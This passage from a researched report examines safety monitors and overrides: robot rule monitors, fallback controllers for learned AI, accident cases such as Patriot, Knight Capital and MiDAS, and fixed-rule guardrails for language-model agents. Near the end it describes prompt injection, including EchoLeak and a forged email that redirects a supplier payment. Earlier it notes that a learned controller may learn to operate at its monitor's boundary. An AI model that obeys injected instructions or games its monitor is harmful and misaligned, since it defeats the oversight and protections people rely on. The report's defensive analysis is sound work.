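- Arm folded, 0.4 to 0.5: lock the arm.
- Arm folded, above 0.5: lock the arm.

The platform can now travel fast with its arm folded, and the arm can extend whenever the platform is slow.

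Even this small problem has 32 combinations. The monitor can brake, lock the arm, do both or do nothing in each of the two folded-arm states, but it can only brake or do nothing in the extended-arm state. Once the tool finds that doing nothing with the arm extended can lead to the catastrophic state, it can discard the 16 combinations that include that choice without testing each one. This search method, called branch and bound, matters more for real robots with many more states.

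A set of rules is safe if the robot can never reach a catastrophic state, and permissive if the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. Masson (2019), in *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems*, found that rules using only braking were safe but not permissive for the actual robot, and that adding a second intervention made them both. The tool has to test for permissiveness separately because a monitor that never let the robot start would also be safe.

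Permissiveness guarantees that the robot can get from one state to another, but it does not limit how often the monitor stops it needlessly on the way. If the speed sensor is noisy, a platform with its arm extended and a true speed of 0.38 might brake every few seconds, even though the rules pass both tests.

### When no set of rules is good enough

The LAAS team and its industrial partners tried SMOF on several robots. The arm example came from a Kuka manufacturing robot, which also had a rule against tilting a box in its gripper too far. A robot from Sterela measured the lamps along airport runways and had to avoid obstacles and prohibited zones. A third robot, from Kuhn, fed livestock.

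In these trials, the tool sometimes found no satisfactory rules and did not explain why. Masson reports that the usual obstacle was permissiveness, since the monitor could keep the robot safe only by restricting it so much that it could not do its job. She added a diagnosis of what the rules prevented and a way to suggest new interventions. Engineers could also replace the general requirement that the robot keep access to all its safe states with a list of the functions it needed. With this relaxed requirement, the tool found one more solution for the arm.

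Relaxing the requirement is sensible if the robot never needs the states it loses. But it is also an easy way for a designer to get an answer. If the list leaves out a rare manoeuvre, such as backing out of a blocked corridor, the monitor may trap the robot there.

Rules that the tool derives separately can conflict when several apply at once. One hazard may require braking while another requires the robot to move out of the way, so the rules need to be checked against each other. The Sterela study included such a check.

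The method does not catch a wrong number in the model. If the platform can accelerate at 0.6 m/s² instead of the model's 0.3, it gains 0.18 m/s before the brakes act and exceeds the limit. The trials show that engineers can use the method on industrial robots. The published summaries give no counts of interventions or accidents in service, so they provide little evidence of how the monitors performed after the trials.

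### Checking the output or checking the plant

Engineers who use a neural network as a controller have even less information for checking it than the EO-1 team had, because the network computes its commands from a very large number of values set during training, and nobody can read its reasons from them. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue that proving the safety of a large network is not practical. Testing alone cannot establish it either, for the same reasons that Butler and Finelli gave for ordinary software. Winther and Fredriksen recommend designing the system so that its safety does not depend on the network.

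A monitor can check each command before it reaches the equipment, as ELEKTRA's safety channel did for signals and later rules did for language-model agents. Or it can let the commands through, watch their effect on the equipment, and take control away if the equipment approaches a dangerous state.

Suppose a learned controller now operates the water tank's inlet valve. An output monitor could block any command to open the inlet when the level is above 80 percent. This rule is simple, but it would also block a brief opening at 82 percent while a large outflow is draining the tank. A state monitor would allow that opening and act only if the water rose too far. It would also detect a rise from another cause, such as a leaking valve, which the output monitor would miss.

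This freedom requires the monitor to take over early enough for the valve to close in time. The water takes 40 seconds to rise from 90 to 100 percent, or a quarter of a percentage point a second. If it takes 12 seconds to detect the problem, change controllers and close the valve, the water rises by at most another 3 points, so a monitor that takes over at 90 percent keeps it below the float switch at 95. If the inlet filled the tank four times as fast, the water would rise by 12 points and overflow. The monitor would then have to take over at about 82 percent and would lose most of its advantage over the output check.

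For equipment that can become dangerous within a fraction of a second, a designer may have no choice but to check the commands.

### Switching back to the old controller

A state monitor also needs a controller to switch to. Many plants already have a conventional one that has worked for years, and Winther and Fredriksen propose keeping it. In every control cycle, the monitor reads the plant's state and selects either the learned controller or the old one for the next cycle. ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published a practice for a similar arrangement in aircraft, called run-time assurance.

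Winther and Fredriksen apply the idea to two kinds of plant.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What keeps the plant safe before the upgrade | A separate safety function, such as the tank's float switch | The control program itself |
| What the new monitor is for | Keeping the learned controller from triggering the safety function too often | Keeping the plant out of danger |
| What the engineers must prove | The new parts cannot interfere with the safety function | The three claims below |

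They prefer the first scenario because the separate safety function still works if the learned controller and the monitor both fail. In that scenario, they treat bad behaviour by the learned controller as mainly a reliability problem, since the worst result should be a shutdown.

This is only partly right, because no safety function works every time. Suppose the float switch fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. If the old controller lets the water reach the switch once a year, the tank floods about once in 1,000 years. If the learned controller lets the water reach it every week, the tank floods about once in 19 years with the same switch. The monitor in the first scenario therefore contributes to safety too, and engineers need to measure how often the learned controller relies on the last defence.

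In the second scenario, the engineers must support three claims:

1. The monitor detects that the plant has left its permitted range and transfers control before the plant becomes unsafe.
2. The old controller can keep the plant safe from the point at which it takes over.
3. Neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

The first claim depends on timing, as in the tank calculation. Winther and Fredriksen suggest supporting the first and second claims with control barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that limit how fast a system may approach a boundary so that it can always stop before crossing it. A speed limit that falls as a vehicle nears a wall works the same way.

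The second claim is easy to underestimate because an old controller's good record comes from conditions it created itself. The tank's original three rules would be a dangerous backup. If the "level high" message goes to the learned controller, the old rules may take over at 92 percent without having received the message and leave the inlet open. Engineers would have to change the rules to check the current level, then retest them from every condition in which they might take over.

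Conventional numerical controllers can fail in a similar way. Many add up past errors to correct a persistent difference from the target. If one keeps adding while another controller operates the valve, it may build up such a large correction that it swings the valve fully open or shut when it takes over. Designers can prevent this by making the stored correction follow the valve's actual position, but only if they remember to. This failure belongs to the third claim, along with more familiar dangers such as a learned controller that uses up the memory of a shared computer.

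Winther and Fredriksen say little about the return to the learned controller. Unless there is a gap between the two thresholds, as there is in VM and JESQ, control may pass back and forth for hours. After several transfers in an hour, it would probably be better to leave the old controller in charge and call an engineer.

### Does the monitor make the learned controller pointless?

A learned controller is useful because it sometimes finds a better action than the old program would have chosen, but a strict monitor can block those actions. Winther and Fredriksen accept this objection for output checks, which discard even a good command if it falls outside the rules. They answer that checking the plant's state gives the controller much more freedom, because it can do anything that keeps the plant within bounds. Their argument doesn't depend on how the controller works, so the controller can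 even keep learning while it runs.

The answer is convincing when the benefit lies well inside the boundary, but weaker when it lies near the edge. Capping the tank level at 90 percent does not reduce the savings from a controller that saves energy by choosing when to fill the tank. But if running the tank at 94 percent would raise production by 5 percent, the monitor prevents that gain even if the learned controller could hold that level perfectly. Moving the boundary would require evidence that the controller can do this, and nobody has that evidence.

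Continued learning also needs more care than their argument suggests. If training rewards production and ignores the monitor's interventions, the controller may learn to operate at the boundary. The three claims might still hold, but the monitor would have to intervene much more often than planned. Training should therefore penalize each intervention.

### What the 2024 guidance covers

The stated purpose of ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report published in January 2024, is to help developers use AI appropriately as part of safety functions. This is more open to AI than IEC 61508, which rated AI fault correction "not recommended" at most safety levels. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

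The document classifies AI technologies by how well they can meet existing safety standards, and their uses by how they affect the final system. Its measures for reducing risk include detecting when to switch away from an AI component, supervising it with constraints that keep the system within safe limits, and combining different components. Rule monitors fit under the first two. The document also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Winther and Fredriksen's more relaxed view of learning is compatible with that warning only if safety depends entirely on components outside the model.

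TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. Ladkin points out that courts may still treat such a document as evidence of what the profession considers good practice, so gaps in it matter.

Ladkin finds one in TR 5469's description of an AI system as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that uses the model, for example to make a prediction. In this description the algorithm contains little knowledge of the application, and engineers can often check it by existing methods. He compares this with adaptive control, in which a neural network adjusts an aircraft's controls during flight. NASA tested such a system in a modified F-15 in the early 2000s, partly so that a pilot could fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network in that system helps determine the commands that move the aircraft, rather than supplying results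 to a conventional program, and a wrong command can cause a crash.

Ladkin emphasises the difference between a prediction and a command, but TR 5469 mentions prediction only as an example, and he acknowledges that he did not explore other outputs. This part of his criticism is weaker than his objection to the claim about the algorithm. If the controller itself has learned its behaviour, existing methods for conventional software cannot show that it is safe, and a developer who followed TR 5469's description literally could look for the danger in the wrong component.

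Ladkin concludes that any safety function for such a controller has to sit between the controller and the equipment that carries out its commands. The EO-1 executive sits in the same place. He expects the safety function to use the same model of the surroundings as the controller. An error in that model would then affect both at the same time.

### A monitor has to sense the hazard

Winther and Fredriksen illustrate their approach with a car. They suggest that AI could handle comfort functions such as smooth cruise control, while simple rules prevent collisions using radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A cable in the road could keep the car in its lane. They call the example simplified and acknowledge that AI may be the only realistic option for some parts of autonomous driving.

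A rule such as "brake if a person is in the way" can be short only if something else has already detected the person. A float can measure a water level directly, and a detector can confirm the position of railway points, but a camera provides millions of brightness values, and usually only another learned system can find a pedestrian in them. If that system misses one person in 1,000, the rule will not trigger for that person, even if it is written correctly. Verifying the rules therefore does not verify the detection system, which is the least certain part of the monitor.

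Ladkin recounts how an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors had registered her, but the software kept reclassifying her during the last five seconds. Masson describes a less serious accident from 2016, when a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping centre drove into a toddler. The child had fallen to the ground, and the robot did not detect him. A rule against hitting people would not have helped if it had relied on the same detection.

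Designers can avoid some of this by monitoring a hazard that is easier to measure. The Sterela robot's monitor used lasers to detect which zones around the robot were occupied. It did not need to identify what was in a zone, so a suitcase could stop the robot as reliably as a person could. This causes few needless stops on a quiet runway, but the same rule might keep the robot from moving at all in a crowded shopping centre. A laser would also miss a child on the floor if it were mounted above the child's height.

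## 2003 to 2023: cases in which the stop or the override failed

Developers of expert systems seldom published the harmful commands that got past their safeguards. Accident investigators, regulators and courts have more reason to, and their most useful accounts include those of the Patriot air-defence missile, a share-trading program at the American broker Knight Capital, and MiDAS, which Michigan used to find unemployment fraud. These systems are comparable to expert systems, though nobody sold them as such, because their harmful actions came from explicit rules that people had written rather than from learned models. In each case, somebody had some power to stop or reverse the action but failed to do so in time.

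### Patriot: a veto with one minute to use it

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises what the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found.

The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Simplified, the computer's rule was "IF an object flies like an anti-radiation missile AND does not answer an identity check, THEN classify it as one." In the identity check, called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a coded radio signal and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically.

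The Tornado met the first condition when it began its descent. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft met the second condition because its IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. The ground crew had tested the equipment before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any check during the mission. Some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit, and the crew had no reason to use the procedure for returning without IFF.

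The battery was using IFF's encrypted Mode 4. It could have had a second check in Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. However, a single power failure in the aircraft could have disabled both modes, so the Mode 1 check may not have been independent of the Mode 4 check.

The Patriot crew, not the computer, fired the missile, after about a minute in which they could have refused. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay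 at a nearby battery and could not see the wider picture of friendly flights.

The crew therefore had a veto, but they had too little time and almost no independent information. Unlike a clinician overriding a drug alert, they had only a symbol on a screen, which showed a missile coming towards them. They followed their rules of engagement. Waiting would also have been dangerous if the missile had been real, so the battery, like a ventilator, had no default that was safe in every case.

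The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, and none did any damage. But Patriots also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. The board thought the largely automatic operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles.

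Those numbers create the same difficulty as rare dangerous orders in a hospital. If the rules mislabelled one sortie in 10,000, they would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be false. A crew trained for a mass attack would have no reason to expect so many false alarms.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. It also recommended repairing Mode 4, which had already performed poorly in many exercises, and improving how air-defence systems share information. The recommendations depend on each other, because an operator with more authority but the same information will probably make the same decision.

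### Knight Capital: an old rule without its stop condition

Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, divided customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its Power Peg function sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was filled. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its computers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. From then on Power Peg had no working stop condition, although this did no harm as long as nothing triggered the function.

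In July 2012 Knight installed a new function to replace Power Peg. The programmers reused the old function's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the router runs. A technician copied the new program to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. A static check of the new program would not have revealed the mistake, because the dangerous rule was in the old copy on the eighth server.

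If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time, the counter stops it after ten purchases. Without the counter, the router keeps sending orders until someone disconnects it. On 1 August 2012 the eighth server did this with real orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders had been filled, but it did not pass this information to the router.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in another 74. It lost over $460 million.

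### Ninety-seven unread warnings

Knight could have found the fault before trading opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived, so the emails did not lead to an override.

Once the market opened, senior staff could see a large position building in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to customers' orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring tool did not display the limit or send alerts, and it fell behind during heavy trading. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a position had come from.

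Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning router, and its technology team looked for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, the team restored the earlier version of the program, a normal response to a bad update, on the seven servers where the new version was working correctly. The earlier version contained the fault, so Power Peg became active on those servers as well and the losses grew faster.

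Disconnecting the router would have delayed some customers' trades, a mild harm compared with millions of unwanted purchases. Knight therefore had a much better fail-safe state than the Patriot crew, but it had no automatic way to enter that state, and no one had clear authority to do it manually.

### What a pre-trade limit does

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, almost two years before the losses. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker with direct access to the market must have controls reasonably designed to reject an order beforehand if:

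- it would take the customer or the broker over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- its price or size is outside set bounds, either alone or combined with other orders over a short period;
- it appears to duplicate another order.

A capital limit has to count unfilled orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a firm with a $2 million limit already holds $1.9 million in shares and sends ten buy orders for $50,000 each before the exchange reports any as filled. Each order alone would fit under the limit, but together they would take the firm to $2.4 million. Knight's limits for its trading groups left out unfilled orders.

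Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit connected to the router would have triggered within about a second, faster than anyone could have read the screen, understood the problem and reached a switch.

The location of a limit also matters. Knight checked orders in several systems before they reached SMARS, but it had too few checks on the orders SMARS sent out. For example, it did not compare outgoing orders with incoming ones. A price control did cover outgoing orders, but it exempted orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

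Knight already used an automatic stop for certain strategies in one trading group. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls mainly by listing them and confirming that they worked. Like the ONCOCIN checker, this review missed whatever nobody had listed, including what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live quotes, and it responded by changing the system involved and adding a checklist rather than conducting a wider review.

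Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). A legal requirement for limits does not ensure that firms choose useful ones. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage regulator FINRA, lists firms that set limits at unreasonable levels for their business and criticises those without adequate procedures for reversing temporary increases. A limit of $10 billion would satisfy a checklist but would have let through all of Knight's mistaken trades, while a very low limit would block customers' ordinary orders.

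### MiDAS: from a missing reply to a tax refund

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It used logic trees, which are branching sets of if-then rules, and could take a case from suspicion to collection without a person:

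1. MiDAS compared records of benefits with employers' reports of wages and flagged differences.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
3. If no answer came, or the claimant chose certain multiple-choice options, it found that the claimant had committed fraud intentionally.
4. It sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
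5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment and then arranged to intercept tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took money from the person's wages.

The third step made a finding about intent, which MiDAS had no means of determining. A claimant could state that a mistake was unintentional and still receive a fraud finding because of another answer. A static check would find no gap in the rules for a missing reply, because they treated it as fraud by default.

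Some of the differences that MiDAS flagged did not exist. If an employer did not provide a weekly breakdown, the agency could average a person's wages over the quarter. Suppose someone claims benefits for six weeks, then finds a job and earns $6,500 in the remaining seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, this is $500 a week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) attributes 72 percent of the reversals in one batch of cases to this averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

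Faulty data caused further trouble. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records, obtained by the Detroit Free Press, of a major problem with importing data. MiDAS often accused people based on incomplete information.

### How many findings were wrong

The 93 percent figure comes from the state's first review. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, and the Associated Press (2017) reports that the state had reviewed 22,427 of them by then. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives a fuller count and covers cases that nobody had appealed.

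| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85 percent |
| Computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44 percent |

Together these percentages imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70 percent of the cases. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases the person had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. "Error" therefore means a false accusation of fraud, and many of the accused did owe some money.

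The lower figure in the second row suggests that investigators caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may have differed from the start. A reversal rate of 44 percent is still very high for decisions that involved a person. One likely reason is that staff could use the same logic trees to make the fraud findings, which left little room for independent judgment.

CSG, a consulting company that advised the agency, had recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. This would have been an interlock before any money was taken, but examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer, which would have given busy examiners an obvious reason to agree. CSG also wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, but that reluctance may have been one of the agency's better safeguards.

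### Why an appeal is a weak override

Claimants could appeal a fraud finding only if they knew about it. The agency sent questionnaires and notices to old addresses, or to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check. The new questionnaire contained no warning that failing to answer would lead to a finding of fraud. Many people learned of the debt after the appeal deadline, and the agency did not state in its notices that it could accept a late appeal for a good reason.

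The lead plaintiff in *Cahoo* last collected benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading its letters because she was no longer seeking benefits. She was partly at fault, but a safeguard that depends on people to keep reading such messages for two years will fail for many of them.

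Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, or about 7 percent. The state later reviewed the other 62,784, and most of those findings were wrong, so the lack of an appeal was poor evidence that a finding was correct. People who did appeal faced long delays. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the agency's total appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

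Agency staff also had little power to interrupt the process. According to another opinion in the same case from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, an agency lawyer recommended against the fraud-finding rules and said that nobody acted on his advice. The manager of the collections unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, her staff told them to hang up and dial another number. In August 2015, the agency's director ordered staff to switch off the automatic decisions after employees warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

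Compensation took much longer. The state said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate lawsuit led to a $20 million settlement, which received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). More than 3,000 people could share in it, according to Pitt Law PC's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, published by the claimants' lawyers. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but a 2019 court decision had reduced the number eligible, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

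Australia made a similar mistake with averages in its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, described how the government spread people's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year and claimed back benefits if the result exceeded the income they had reported. It then left them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. The responsible department had received legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, that the method did not comply with the law, but officials failed to act on it. The commission found the scheme neither fair nor legal. The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation on top of refunds, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

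### When silence counts as permission

In all three of the main cases, a missing message contributed to the harmful action. The Tornado was classified as a missile partly because it did not answer, the router kept trading because it received no notice that the orders had been filled, and MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as proof of fraud. Railway engineers, by contrast, design signals to stay at stop until every required report has arrived.

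Knight could easily have followed the railway's example by pausing its router, and Michigan by sending cases to a person. The Patriot designers had a harder problem. A real missile never answers an identity check, so holding fire whenever no answer came would have let missiles through.

| | Safeguard that failed | How it failed | Would a better rule alone have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
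| Patriot | The crew's veto | Too slow, with no independent information; the IFF fault was unknown to the Tornado's crew | Probably, for this aircraft |
| Knight Capital | Automatic limit on outgoing orders | Absent | Yes, for this fault |
| Knight Capital | Staff's power to halt the router | Too slow, with no procedure; the early warnings went unread | Yes, for this fault |
| MiDAS | Human review before collection | Absent in cases the computer decided alone | Only in part |
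| MiDAS | Appeal | Placed after the finding, and unknown to many claimants | Only in part |

Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado. They would not have helped in the other shooting, in which the computer labelled the aircraft a ballistic missile, and they might have caused the system to miss a real weapon that flew in an unexpected way. At Knight, restoring the counter or deleting Power Peg would have prevented the losses of 1 August, but neither would have stopped the bad quotes of October 2011. A cap on the firm's total exposure can limit the losses from both kinds of mistake, even if no one predicts them.

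Better rules could have prevented many of Michigan's false accusations, for instance by banning the use of averaged income and never treating a claimant's failure to respond as evidence of fraud. But rules could not have supplied missing records or determined what a claimant intended. For those cases, the best available rule is one that requires the system to stop and refer the case to a person with the time and authority to disagree.

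The time available explains little about these failures. The Patriot crew had a minute, Knight had an hour and a half between the first email and the market's opening, and Michigan's claimants had 30 days. The longer periods did not help because the people involved did not know there was anything to stop.

### What accident reports cannot count

These accounts cannot show how often such safeguards fail, because investigators choose events in which something went wrong and seldom record the days when an operator refused a bad command or a limit blocked one. Investigators also find contributing faults by working backwards from the event. Other batteries may have lacked Mode 1 codes for weeks without shooting at anyone, so the missing codes in this case do not show how dangerous that fault usually is.

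Two Patriot incidents in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the rate below one in 500,000 observations. Neither rate measures how often the rules were wrong, because crews may have rejected other false labels that nobody counted.

Michigan is a partial exception, because the state reviewed tens of thousands of decisions and not just the ones that had caused a scandal. But the 70 percent is the share of unappealed accusations that proved false. It does not measure how many real frauds MiDAS missed or how likely an honest claimant was to be accused. Calculating that likelihood would also require the number of honest claimants MiDAS did not accuse.

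## 2025 and 2026: fixed rules that check language-model agents

Knight Capital had too few checks on the orders its router sent out. Developers of language-model agents also have to decide where to put checks. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. In an agent, another program gives the model a list of tools, such as "send email" or "pay supplier". The model writes a request to use one, called a tool call. The other program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the task is finished.

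The model may make a harmful call by mistake or because someone has tricked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had typed them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let a specially written email expose private data without any action by the user.

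A symbolic guardrail checks a tool call against fixed, explicit rules before the call reaches the tool. It can permit, block or change the call, or refer it to a person. It does the same job as ELEKTRA's safety bag, but checks the output of a language model instead of the logic channel's.

### A rule for a payment agent

AgentSpec, from Singapore Management University, is a language for writing rules that check language-model agents. Each rule names a trigger, a condition and an enforcement (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025). The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to use a certain tool. If the condition is true when the event occurs, AgentSpec carries out the enforcement.

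Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers. A developer could write this rule:

```
rule @stop_unmatched_payment
trigger pay_supplier
check !matches_approved_invoice
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition refers to a short function that the developer writes in ordinary code. Here the function looks up the invoice in the company's accounts and returns "true" only if an approved, unpaid invoice has the same amount and bank account as the proposed payment.

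| | Permitted call | Blocked call |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | An employee asks the agent to pay invoice 883 | A forged email tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks |
| Tool call | Pay $1,200 to account 4471 | Pay $1,200 to account 9902 |
| Approved invoice 883 | $1,200 to account 4471 | $1,200 to account 4471 |
| "Does not match" | False | True |
| Result | The payment runs | The agent stops before paying |

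The rule doesn't need to recognise the email as a forgery. It compares the payment with a record that the email has not changed.

AgentSpec can stop the agent, prompt the user to approve the action, or run a different action that the developer chose in advance. It can also send the model the rule it broke and have it propose another action. This last response is less predictable than the check that triggered it because it uses a language model again.

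An action that matches no rule goes ahead. The payment rule blocks anything it cannot match to an invoice, but it applies to only one tool. If someone later adds a "refund customer" tool without writing a rule for it, the agent can use it to send money unchecked. Static checking would not reveal this gap, since no rule mentions refunds.

### How AgentSpec performed

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on a coding agent. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. By their published counts, the agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because none of the 58 programs contained the fault the instruction asked for. In the other 23 categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or about 91 percent.

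The researchers then acted as the user and inspected the flagged programs. They let about one in six run because those programs could do no harm. Since every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, the result doesn't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

The second test used an agent that controlled a robotic arm. Without rules, it carried out 79 percent of the instructions that would break or drop something and 29 percent of those that would create a fire hazard. The rules reduced the share of hazardous instructions it carried out to zero in all ten categories. One rule handled 96 of the 250 risky scenarios by itself. It let the agent pour liquid only into objects listed as suitable, such as houseplants. The share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, which is a modest loss if the hazards are serious.

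The third test covered eight situations in which a self-driving system had broken traffic laws or become stuck. AgentSpec prevented all eight, but the researchers took both the situations and the rules from an earlier project. The result therefore shows that AgentSpec can carry out those rules, but provides little evidence of how it would handle other situations.

The checks added little delay. Checking a condition took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks took 25 seconds on average. When a person has to be asked, the delay depends on how long they take to answer.

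### Rules written by a language model

Writing rules by hand takes time, so Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write them. They gave it descriptions of the agent and its tools, three sample rules and, for two of the three agents, a tenth of the risky cases. They tested its rules on the remaining cases.

For the coding agent, o1's rules caught 87 percent of the risky programs. They missed some of the others because o1 had generalised too little. Given examples of important system files, for instance, it wrote a rule that protected those files but not similar ones.

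The robot results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe them in two conflicting ways. They report a precision of 95.56 percent and a recall of 70.96 percent. By the usual definitions, nearly all the actions that the rules stopped were risky, but the rules missed about 29 percent of the risky actions. Elsewhere, the paper gives 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, so the miss rate could be about 4 percent or about 29 percent.

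Some of o1's rules were also too strict. A rule meant to prevent unsafe pouring banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. o1's rules for the car prevented five of the eight violations. One limited speed in fog or rain only in the fast lane, and another made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres.

Human rule writers produce the same gaps and bad numbers. A person can correct these errors before anyone uses the rules, which is an advantage over asking a language model to judge every action as it happens. But the reviewer has to notice what is missing, and the rule about system files looks complete to anyone who doesn't know which other files matter.

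### Which requirements a fixed rule can enforce

Wang and colleagues chose risks that they could write rules for. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University instead started from the requirements that other researchers had set for agents. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, they reviewed 80 agent safety and security benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

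Most of these benchmarks contained nothing that could be turned into a rule. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety requirements and relied on its common sense. Another 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining the term. Only seven stated requirements precisely enough to check, and in two of those the requirements applied to single tasks. The other five tested agents with a narrow job, such as changing airline bookings.

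Hong and colleagues analysed two of these five, one for an airline agent and one for an in-car voice assistant. They added a third set of requirements for an assistant that handles medical records. That assistant had no suitable written policy, so language models generated one, partly from an automated hazard analysis. The researchers then decided whether fixed rules could enforce each requirement.

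| Agent | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 | 82 percent |
| Car assistant | 18 | 17 | 94 percent |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 | 60 percent |
| **All** | **126** | **93** | **74 percent** |

They considered six kinds of rule:

- **Input check:** before cancelling a ticket, confirm that it belongs to the customer.
- **Format check:** reject any output that is neither a valid tool call nor a message to the user.
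- **Confirmation:** have the program, not the model, ask the customer to confirm a cancellation.
- **Fixed reply:** show a standard summary after a cancellation instead of one the model writes.
- **Order of steps:** block all other tools until the customer has logged in.
- **Information flow:** keep other passengers' details from reaching the agent.

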